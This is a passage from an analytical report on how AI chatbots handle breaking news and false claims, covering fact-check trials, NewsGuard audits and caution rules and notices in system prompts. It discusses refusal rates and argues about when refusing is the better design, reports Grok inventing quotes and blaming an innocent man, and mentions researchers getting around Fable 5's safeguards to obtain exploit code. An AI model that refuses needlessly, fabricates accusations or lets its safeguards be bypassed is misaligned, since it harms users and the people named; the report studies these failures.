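Five errors persisted. Two Gemini models, for example, still said that an AI-generated picture of Earth was a real photo from the Artemis II Moon mission, although Grok and another Gemini model had found and used the fact check. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which had earlier invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Grok corrected that error after publication but then said that Mamdani was not the mayor. He took office in January 2026, so Grok may have relied on what it had learned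 in training.

Some of the improvement could be chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* makes a rough estimate possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers there, and its verdicts on the same question differed in 17% of comparisons. The share of errors that recur when someone asks again is then

1 − 17 ÷ (2 × 13.5) = 0.37.

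Nearly two thirds of the model's errors on those claims would have disappeared if it had been asked again immediately, with no new information. The other chatbots' answers in that test varied much less, though they also made fewer errors. Chance probably doesn't explain the corrections where a model cited the new fact check, but it could explain some of the others. Asking each question several times before and after the fact check was published would have separated its effect from chance.

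### The companies' objections

Google said Full Fact had tested out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that most people don't use. Google repeated the questions on the Gemini website and reported that the chatbot consistently debunked the claims. OpenAI likewise said the API doesn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves.

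OpenAI's point about the links is the most serious one. A model that can't open a post can only guess what it shows from the wording of the question. This might explain why ChatGPT said an AI-generated picture of a political rally showed a car boot sale, and why Gemini 3.1 Pro said it showed the back of a bus. But ordinary users also paste links into chatbots, and a model that can't see the picture should say so.

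Google's complaint about old models is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. It is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to the newest generation when the trial ran and still got seven claims wrong. Full Fact acknowledges that it can't tell which versions people are using in the apps. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when articles about the claims were already online. The retest shows that Gemini can find a published correction, which Full Fact had also observed, but not what Gemini would have said before those articles appeared.

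### Chatbots compared with search engines

In the August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda. The test used 15 false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the testers wrote two questions about each story, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had. In mid-July they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with access to the web.

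An answer counted as a successful debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, examined the evidence accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the 180 answers met this standard, and some of the other 45 or so were partly right. Meta AI, for example, said that the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that imitated it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

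To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots still failed less often than Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. This is a strong result, because a search engine passed with even one good link, which a user would still have to choose over the bad ones.

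The AI summaries did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The difference suggests that adding a language model to a search engine doesn't by itself produce good answers.

Google disagreed with the method, saying that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. Microsoft said that its summaries were based on search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions its summaries had failed on, those questions no longer produced a summary. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are vulnerable. A favourable result from a test it helped to design is therefore more credible.

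### Why some tests look so much better than others

The chatbots in these tests faced different kinds of claim at different stages:

| Evidence | Kind of claim | What was available online | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk case, September 2025 | A death and the identity of a suspect | Confirmation of the death, but no official name for the suspect | Repeated denials and wrong names |
| Full Fact before publication, 2026 | Mostly pictures and videos | Often no published check | 33 claims with errors, out of an unknown number |
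| Full Fact after publication, 2026 | The same claims | At least one fact check | 5 old errors and 1 new one |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Stories spread by foreign states | False stories and, for at least some, published rebuttals | About 75% debunked |
| Guerra and colleagues, 2026 | Invented claims on uncovered subjects | Only the planted page | Page surfaced in 31% of answers |

Newer models may account for part of the difference. NPR and NewsGuard used the current public chatbots in July 2026, while Full Fact's list includes two Gemini models from 2025. But Grok did badly in September 2025 and again in Full Fact's trial, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still made errors. Nobody has tested old and new models on the same claims within hours of an event, so we don't know how much they have improved at this task.

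The kind of claim probably matters more. Each story in the NPR test made a statement about a named event, such as who had shelled a monastery in Kyiv, so a chatbot could check it by reading. Most of Full Fact's claims depended on where an image came from. A chatbot could know every reported fact about the Artemis II mission and still be unable to tell whether a picture of Earth was genuine.

Timing matters because it determines whether a rebuttal exists. Full Fact's trial gives the most direct evidence, since the claims stayed the same and the main change was that a fact check had appeared. Time alone is not enough. Guerra and colleagues recorded answers more than three weeks after putting pages with invented claims online, and the pages still surfaced because nobody had published anything to contradict them.

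Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Claude's results in the NPR test are consistent with this, because state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story.

A prominent controversy should become easier for chatbots to handle within a day or two, as news organisations report what is known and fact-checkers check the most popular rumours. A local dispute or an accusation against a little-known person is harder because few journalists will cover it, and the first false account may remain the only one a search can find.

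## General rules of caution

A caution rule is a general instruction or trained habit for handling uncertain or contested matters. Because it names no particular event, it already applies when a controversy breaks and a search may find only rumours, whereas a company can correct its chatbot about a specific event only after hearing of it. Some caution rules deal with facts the model may lack, and others with judgments on which people disagree.

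### Neither confirming nor denying

The 9 November 2026 version of Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 ends with rules about facts that may be out of date. The model should answer as a highly informed person from May 2025 would if talking to someone from the present day. For news and current office-holders, it should give its latest information, say that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. If it can't use search to check a claim about events after May 2025, it should neither confirm nor deny the claim.

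Suppose a user with search switched off asks this model why American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Under these rules, it would reply that Maduro was president of Venezuela in May 2025, that it can't tell whether he has been captured since, and that a web search would answer that. Replying "That didn't happen", as ChatGPT did in January, would break the rules.

The rule also helps when a question rests on a false premise. The model gives the same reply whether the event is real or invented, and isn't wrong either way. The drawback is that the user learns nothing about the event without searching.

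These rules depend on the model noticing that a claim may concern an event after its cutoff. A startling claim is a good hint, but the question "Which party does this senator belong to?" contains no claim to confirm or deny, even if the senator has since switched parties. Anthropic covers such questions with a broader instruction to flag any knowledge that later events could have made outdated, which, taken literally, includes nearly everything the model knows about living people, companies and laws. Anthropic also wants the model to mention its cutoff only when relevant, so the model has to guess which facts have probably changed.

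Such a rule may also make a model hedge more without hedging on the right facts, because models are poor at identifying which of their answers are reliable.

The same prompt has a stricter rule for children's over-the-counter medicines. If the model can't search for the product's label, it should give no dose from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. This rule is easier to follow because it depends on the subject of the question, which the model can read, rather than on its confidence. Anthropic could write a similar rule for news, such as never naming an office-holder from memory. That would prevent many outdated answers, but also many correct ones.

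Anthropic doesn't rely on the general rules alone, since the same prompt also states who won the 2024 presidential election.

### How OpenAI and xAI handle uncertain facts

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a document on how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is mainly for people, and the company also trains and tests its models against it. It usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within three months, and the company acknowledges that its public models don't yet fully follow it. A new rule in the Model Spec may therefore take some time to affect ChatGPT, whereas a new line in the Opus 4.6 prompt applies from the next conversation.

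The Model Spec ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. Users can change the default of truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, but the model may adapt its tone and style to context. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" at the lower of these two levels. If OpenAI has kept that ranking, a user's brisk manner could lead the model to hedge less. The model still shouldn't make false statements, because the rules against lying and factual errors rank higher.

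The latest Model Spec also tells the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources", as OpenAI pointed out to NPR. That is sound advice for settled science, but reliable sources sometimes get breaking news wrong. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people on social media misread flight-tracking data and claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The Telegraph and News.com.au, which NewsGuard scores 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, ran the story. The airline and the flight-tracking site denied it. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*).

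xAI, the company behind Grok, has told its model to distrust the media. Fortune (2025) reports that an update to Grok's system prompt in about May 2025 warned it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Grok's account on X endorsed the cargo-plane story in June anyway. An instruction to distrust the press in general doesn't help a model work out which report is wrong.

In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. A copy of the prompt from later that month, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also tells Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from X users are biased, and requires empirical evidence for "politically incorrect" claims. When a controversial question needs a search, the prompt tells Grok to look for sources representing all parties.

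A bad general rule can do damage quickly. Grok posted antisemitic remarks that July, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison did not find that line in the prompts xAI had published, so a published prompt may differ from the one in use. These versions are also more than a year old.

### Rules for contested judgments

Many controversies depend on judgments, such as whether a politician acted honourably. The Opus 4.6 prompt has several rules for these. If a user asks for arguments for a position, the model should present the best case its defenders would make, attribute it to them and end with opposing views or disputed evidence. It may keep its own opinion on contested political topics to itself. If a user demands a one-word answer about a contested issue or person, it may decline and give a fuller answer.

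This last rule first appeared in April 2026, in the prompt for Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that people had been forcing chatbots to answer controversial questions with one word and then sharing screenshots. By November the rule was also in the older model's prompt. The Grok prompt of 13 July 2025 has a rule for the same situation.

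OpenAI's defaults are similar in that its models should discuss the subject but withhold a verdict. Under the 2025 rules, which discourage outright avoidance, the model should take an objective point of view and be willing to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the statement that refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda".

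Giving two accounts equal space suits disagreements about values, but it works less well for disagreements about facts because it may make the weaker account look stronger than it is. The Model Spec guards against this by instructing the assistant to emphasise the positions with the most scientific support. But a model without search can only judge that support as it stood at the training cutoff.

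### Recognising that something is contested

A model can follow a rule about contested people or questions only if it recognises that the rule applies. In July 2025, for example, Grok 4 searched for the views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering a question about American immigration policy, although the official prompt didn't tell it to. It didn't look him up when asked for the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* infers that the model searched for his views only when it expected to make a political or social judgment. It must therefore have classified the question before deciding how to answer.

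A model learns which subjects are contentious from its training data, so a general rule of caution works for a subject like immigration, which was contentious before every current model's cutoff and still is. The rule fails when a controversy begins after the cutoff. For example, a children's author may have a spotless reputation until a year after the cutoff, when several writers accuse her of plagiarism. A user asks, "Is she a good role model? Yes or no." Nothing in the model's parameters marks her as contested, so it answers "Yes", and the user posts a screenshot. The rule would have protected the company if the question had been about a president.

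If an inquiry clears someone after a model's training cutoff, the model may keep treating the case as unresolved and repeat accusations that few people still believe.

A search would show the plagiarism dispute, but the model may well not search, because the question contains no word like "latest" or "now" and seems easy to answer from memory.

Some rules avoid the problem because they apply regardless of a person's reputation. For example, Opus 4.6 should avoid creative writing about any real, named public figure. That protects against scandals nobody has heard of yet, but it also rules out harmless requests such as a birthday poem about a footballer. Even this rule can fail for someone who became famous last month, because the model may take them for a private person or a fictional character.

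Anthropic could similarly extend its rule on one-word answers to cover moral verdicts on all living people. If one in 1,000 of the people users ask about had lost their good reputation since the cutoff (an invented figure), the model would give unnecessarily guarded answers about 999 people to avoid a bad answer about one. The true share is probably higher, because users ask more often about people in the news. It also rises as the model ages, so a rule that is too strict at launch may be reasonable two years later.

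### How companies test for even-handedness

Before each launch, Anthropic gives its models requests that express views from across the political spectrum and compares the quality of the answers. A model that writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other scores poorly. In an April 2026 post about elections, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It attributes this even-handedness mainly to training, which the system prompt reinforces.

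A model could avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every political request, so Anthropic tested its models on 300 legitimate election requests as well as 300 harmful ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

OpenAI described its own test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from a charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model grades the answers on five faults:

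- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. The models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal questions.

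Neither test is designed to cover new disputes. OpenAI took its topics from the main American party platforms, such as immigration and energy, and from long-running cultural questions, such as gender roles. Parties usually rewrite their platforms only every four years. Anthropic has published its questions so that others can repeat the test, but the published set won't cover later disputes unless someone updates it. The tests therefore check the rules on subjects that the models can easily identify as contested.

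Two other features of the test limit what OpenAI's results can show about recent events. The company left out web search, which would supply most of the information about a new dispute. The grader is also a frozen model, so it might not detect that an answer had left out one side of a dispute that began after the grader's cutoff.

OpenAI applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT answers, which presumably included some about current disputes, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed any political bias. The figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one answer in 1,000 were political, up to 10% of those could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

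Balanced wording can also hide a partisan source. In September 2026, NewsGuard examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of them (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one identified such a site as partisan. An answer that cites one of these sites without saying it is partisan could do well on all five of OpenAI's measures and still draw its facts from a political network. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells labels that warn about such sites, but the difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

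Companies could address much of this by adding a few new disputes to their tests each month, turning on search, and using graders who have read the news.

### The dispute over the motive for Charlie Kirk's killing

Kirk's killing in September 2025 led to an argument that was partly factual and partly political. Prosecutors charged Tyler Robinson, whom Utah officials and the charging documents described as left-leaning. According to text messages filed in the case, he told his partner he had had enough of Kirk's hatred. Some commentators nevertheless suggested the gunman was right-wing.

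The Washington Free Beacon's *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’* accuses chatbots of making the same mistake. The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, asked several of them to name a recent American assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology". ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity named Kirk's. ChatGPT added that investigators had not publicly confirmed such a motive. Perplexity also listed the killing of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman, which it dated to June 2024, a year too early.

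The Free Beacon appears to be the only outlet that has published these answers. It doesn't report how often it asked each question, and Google told it that its engineers couldn't reproduce Gemini's reply. CBS News and NewsGuard found errors in chatbots' answers about the case, but these concerned Kirk's death and the suspect's identity, not the motive. The complaint about motive therefore rests on one source with a clear political outlook, although its detailed quotations make it plausible that the chatbots gave these answers at least once.

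The answers may have causes other than political bias. The question assumes there was a recent right-wing assassination, and Kirk's was the most famous recent killing with "right-wing" in much of its coverage, usually as a description of the victim. A chatbot that matched the words without checking whom they described would make this mistake. Gemini seems to have made a different one. It called the September killing the only fatal right-wing terrorist incident of the first half of 2025, which is impossible. It probably attached a finding from a study of those six months to the wrong death.

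ChatGPT's answers are better evidence of uneven treatment. When asked about right-wing killings, ChatGPT listed Kirk's killing even though the motive was unconfirmed. When asked about left-wing killings, it said it could find no clear case and cited the unconfirmed motive as a reason not to count Kirk's. It should have applied the same standard to both. Anthropic's paired requests could detect such inconsistency, but only if someone had added Kirk's killing to the questions.

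ChatGPT also called left-wing assassinations "exceptionally rare" in recent American history. The Free Beacon contrasts this with a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, in which left-wing terrorism outpaced right-wing terrorism in 2025 for the first time in three decades. The study doesn't refute ChatGPT's statement, because it covers terrorism of all kinds and ended before Kirk's death. But it shows how a year of events can change a pattern that a model learned from decades of text.

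After the Free Beacon contacted the companies, Perplexity described Robinson as increasingly left-leaning, and Gemini replaced Kirk's killing with Hortman's. The Free Beacon also considers the motive for Hortman's killing unclear. As in the Maduro case, the changes could be due to chance, new coverage or manual corrections.

General rules would have helped only partly. A model without search should have neither confirmed nor denied any motive. With search, the most useful answer would have reported the prosecutors' allegations as allegations, along with the evidence for them. An answer that balanced "some say left-wing" against "some say right-wing" would have technically followed the rules on even-handedness but left out the court documents.

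### What happened when chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard's regular audits give some idea of what happens when chatbots become less cautious. Each audit uses ten false claims from the news. Testers ask about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading question that assumes it is true, and in a malicious request that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). An audit of ten chatbots therefore produces 300 answers.

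| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The June figures come from Talbot and Olson, and the July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Both audits included an eleventh chatbot.

NewsGuard (2025) said in the headline of its press release that the average "fail rate" had doubled in a year. That figure refers to repeated falsehoods, which rose from 18% to 35%. But as NewsGuard explains in the release, its broader fail rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. Correct answers rose from 51% to 65%.

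How an audit counts refusals can thus determine whether chatbots seem to be getting better or worse. In an earlier NewsGuard audit on Russian disinformation, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim and another 29 did so with a disclaimer. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, the remaining 389 contained no misinformation, but 144 of these were refusals. The failure rate is 32% if refusals don't count as failures and 57% if they do. Under the stricter count, a model without search that follows Anthropic's neither-confirm-nor-deny rule would fail every question about a new event.

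According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots that gained web search stopped citing their cutoffs or declining sensitive topics, and began repeating what they found on unreliable sites. The report calls this change "a structural tradeoff". Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that searching and answering more often also made the chatbots more accurate on some questions.

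The results for individual chatbots, reported by The Decoder, complicate this explanation. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT 40% and Perplexity 47%. A year earlier, Perplexity had debunked every claim, so a drop in refusals cannot explain its decline. Because each chatbot counts for a tenth of the average, Perplexity alone accounts for 4.7 of the 17 points by which false answers rose.

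The audit results also vary a lot from month to month. False answers rose 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as over the whole year. With only ten claims in each audit, one convincing hoax can move the average by several points. In August, for example, six of the ten chatbots repeated an invented insult that a Russian influence operation had attributed to Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The fall in refusals looks like a real trend, since it continued through all four audits, but the doubling of false answers may partly reflect an easy month in 2024 and a hard one in 2025.

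NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That rate was lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026 and offers the results to readers who register. Two other results from the summer of 2026 show how much these rates depend on which chatbots are tested and what they are asked. In the NPR test in July, which included no malicious requests, chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53% of the time.

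### When abstaining is better than answering

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots gave up 31 points of refusals and gained 14 points of correct answers and 17 points of false ones. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much harm a false answer does. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −c. The average value of an answer was then

August 2024: 0.51 − 0.18c

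August 2025: 0.65 − 0.35c

The two are equal when 0.14 = 0.17c, or c ≈ 0.82. If a false answer does more than 0.82 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the more cautious chatbots of 2024 were better. Most people would probably put the harm of a false news report at least that high, so on these figures giving up that caution seems to have done more harm than good.

The calculation assumes that all correct answers are equally valuable and all false ones equally harmful. It also assumes that declining to answer neither helps nor harms the user, that the claims were equally difficult in both years, and that real questions resemble NewsGuard's.

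The result is sensitive to several of these assumptions. NewsGuard itself argues that refusing "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark". If an abstention has a cost a, the break-even point becomes

c = 0.82 + 1.82a.

If leaving someone uninformed does half as much harm as a correct answer does good (a = 0.5), caution is better only when a false answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. But a third of NewsGuard's questions were malicious requests, and refusing to help someone spread a hoax may be as good as debunking it, which would lower the break-even point.

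The choice of months and chatbots matters even more:

| Compared with August 2024 | Added correct answers | Added false answers | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 14 points | 17 points | 0.82 |
| June 2025 | 9 points | 10.5 points | 0.86 |
| August 2025 without Perplexity | 20.7 points | 13.7 points | 1.5 |
| July 2025 | 24 points | 2 points | 12 |

The row without Perplexity is calculated on the assumption that the published averages weight all ten chatbots equally. It shows more fairly what happens when chatbots stop refusing, because Perplexity's decline had another cause. On the July figures, answering more often was clearly worthwhile. The audits therefore don't establish that chatbots should return to their 2024 refusal rates.

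The old refusals seem to have been better than random. Suppose the nine other chatbots' results changed only because they began answering questions they used to refuse. They would then have got about 60% of those questions right, compared with about 70% of the ones they answered in 2024. A chatbot that abstains mainly on its weakest answers loses fewer correct answers for each false one it avoids than a chatbot that abstains at random.

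For a single question, the same values give a simple rule. If p is the chance that the answer is correct, answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c. It beats abstaining when

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

| Harm of a false answer (c) | Minimum chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Getting a television budget wrong does little harm, so a chatbot that is 60% sure of the figure might reasonably give it. But it would need to be almost certain before naming a murder suspect. When Grok blamed a retired banker for Kirk's death, the harm to him was far greater than the benefit a user would have got from hearing the right name a day early. Anthropic's rule on children's medicines fits the same reasoning, because a wrong dose can injure a child and the correct one is on the label. Anthropic's general rule on events after the training cutoff doesn't distinguish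 between a television budget and a murder suspect.

The formula requires a reliable estimate of p, which models often lack for recent events. Models can reduce this problem by attributing a claim to its source without vouching for it. In the NPR test, researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This answer tells a user more than a refusal would.

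Such a warning has to come early in the answer. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that a caveat is better than nothing but doubted that it helps much if readers must first scroll through several repetitions of the false claim.

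## Notices written into the system prompt

A notice is a short statement of fact that an employee adds to the system prompt. The model can draw on it in every new conversation until the company deletes it. General rules can stop a model from giving a wrong answer about an event after its training cutoff, while a notice lets it tell the user what happened.

Models usually accept what a notice states, partly because post-training teaches them to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message. In ClashEval, models that remembered a fact wrongly usually adopted the correct version from a text they were given, even though the text lacked that authority.

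A user can try to exploit this by typing a fake notice. Anthropic warns Haiku 4.5 that a user's message may contain text falsely attributed to the company. But the warning is about text that pushes the model to act against its values, so it doesn't cover a forged announcement that a politician has resigned.

### The election notice

Since at least November 2025, Haiku 4.5's prompt has included a notice about the 2024 US presidential election. It states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris, took office on 20 January 2025 and is the current president. It ends with an instruction not to mention any of this unless it is relevant.

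Oddly, the model needs this notice even though the election and the inauguration both came before its reliable cutoff at the end of January 2025. Opus 4.6's reliable cutoff is four months later, and its prompt contains the same notice almost word for word. Willison explains that without it, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election.

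This explanation fits the way models learn. By early 2025, the web had four years of articles rebutting the claim that Trump won the 2020 election, and only a few months of text about his win in 2024. A model trained on both could easily mistake "Trump won" for the older false claim. In this case the notice outweighs the older text rather than filling a gap in the model's knowledge.

Willison doesn't describe a test, however, and Anthropic's published prompts don't include a reason for the notice. Anthropic may have copied it from an older prompt without checking whether Opus 4.6 still needed it. Anyone with API access could test whether the model needs the notice by asking it who is president, since the API leaves the notice out.

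Anthropic dropped the notice from the system prompt for Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. Willison attributes this to the model's reliable cutoff of January 2026, which gave it a full year of text about Trump's second term. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's page for the prompt, reproduces the prompt in English and shows that the company had not restored the notice by 9 November. The training data for Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 is fixed, so their prompts still include the notice.

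A notice can still be useful when a model's cutoff is later than the event it describes. The prompts for all four of these models, including Opus 5, also state that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline has been permanently disconnected, and name another one. NEDA closed its helpline in 2023, before Opus 5's cutoff of May 2026, but many older web pages still recommend it. Sending someone in distress to a disconnected helpline is harmful enough to justify the notice, even if the model would rarely make that mistake.

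### The export-controls notice

The other notice about a public event concerns the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It appears in Haiku 4.5's prompt and, word for word, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). The paragraph contains:

- the dates of the models' release, their suspension (12 June), the end of the export controls and the return of access (1 July), with a link to a statement by Anthropic
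- an explanation that these events came after the training data, so the model knows of them only from the notice
- an instruction to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny the suspension
- an instruction to treat the controls like any other current political topic, giving a fair account without personal opinions
- a warning that things may have changed, so the model should search if it can and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website

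The instruction to confirm the events is necessary because the same prompt has a general rule against confirming or denying anything after the cutoff. Without an exception, the model could decline to confirm facts stated in its own prompt. The explanation of where the facts come from is probably meant to keep the model from inventing details. A model that treats the suspension as something it learned in training might add plausible but made-up details, such as a quotation from an official.

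Willison (2026) quoted the notice in August and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The notice is factually accurate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The notice gives no reason for the controls, though. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. A model with only the notice lacks both the government's concern and Anthropic's reply, so it can't describe the dispute fairly unless it searches.

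The notice also leaves out whom the order covered. The government barred access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The notice says Anthropic suspended access "to comply with" the controls, which could easily lead the model to answer yes if a user asks whether the government banned Americans from using Fable 5.

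The link doesn't fully solve these problems. It leads to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the suspension. The company says the order is probably a misunderstanding and argues that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of leading models. It describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and doesn't mention the code that exploited one of them. A model that follows its instructions will therefore stay neutral but refer the user to one party's argument, written before that party published its fuller account. A link to the later post would have been better, and a link to independent reporting would have been better than either.

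### Which models have the notices

All of these models have reliable cutoffs before June 2026, so none of them could have learned about the suspension in training. Only two have the notice about it in their system prompts.

| Model | Reliable cutoff | Date of prompt | Election notice | Export-controls notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | January 2025 | 9 November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 9 November 2026 | Yes | No |
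| Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 9 November 2026 | No | No |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | No | No |
| Opus 5 | May 2026 | 9 November 2026 | No | Yes |

If a user with search switched off asks why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, Haiku 4.5 can confirm the suspension and give the dates because Anthropic included them in its system prompt. Opus 4.6 is larger and newer, but Anthropic doesn't mention the suspension in its prompt, so it should reply that it can't tell whether the suspension happened.

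The most surprising omission is in the published prompt for Fable 5, the suspended model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its prompt page, still listed only the launch-day version, from three days before the suspension. Users who asked the model in July why it had been unavailable may have got no explanation unless it searched.

Anthropic hasn't explained the pattern. It may add such notices only to models it counts as current. When Anthropic added the notice to Haiku 4.5's prompt on 7 October, the prompt still listed Haiku 4.5 among the company's most recent models, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 already belonged to earlier generations. But Anthropic edited the prompts for both Opus models on 30 October and again on 9 November, so adding one more paragraph would have taken little effort.

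The notice also arrived late. Opus 5's first published prompt included it on 24 July, six weeks after the suspension began. Haiku 4.5's prompt did not include it until almost four months after the suspension began, when access had been back for more than three months. Editing a prompt takes minutes, but someone has to decide the edit is worth making, and nobody did so for Haiku 4.5 while the models were unavailable and people had most reason to ask about the suspension.

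One benefit of the delay was that by late July, Anthropic could describe the whole episode in one paragraph. A notice written on 13 June would have had to describe the models as suspended, and unless someone corrected it on 1 July, it would have caused new false answers.

### Where published notices don't apply

Anthropic's *System prompts*, the introduction to its prompt pages, describes two large gaps in what those pages cover. Updates to the prompts don't apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with search on, use unpublished versions.

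Because of the first gap, a newspaper's reader service built on Opus 4.6 could tell readers that Trump isn't president, if Willison is right about the model's behaviour. The newspaper's developers might never think to test this, because the same model gives the right answer on claude.ai.

Anthropic probably uses the same text in chats with and without search, although outsiders can't confirm this from the published pages. In the export-controls notice, the company tells the model to look for newer information "when it can search", which would be pointless if the notice appeared only in chats without search.

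Willison adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its published prompt, the model described additional instructions on search, memory and other tools. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic acknowledges about unpublished versions. If a notice is missing from a published prompt, we can therefore conclude only that some users don't get it.

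Little is publicly known about other companies' notices. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products, although xAI has published some of Grok's.

### How notices go stale

A notice can become outdated, just as training data can. For example, in July Anthropic wrote in Opus 5's prompt that safeguards may redirect a request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and that the user may be confused because "it's very recent!" Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to the same paragraph on 30 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but left the remark in place both times. By the second update, the arrangement was at least three months old.

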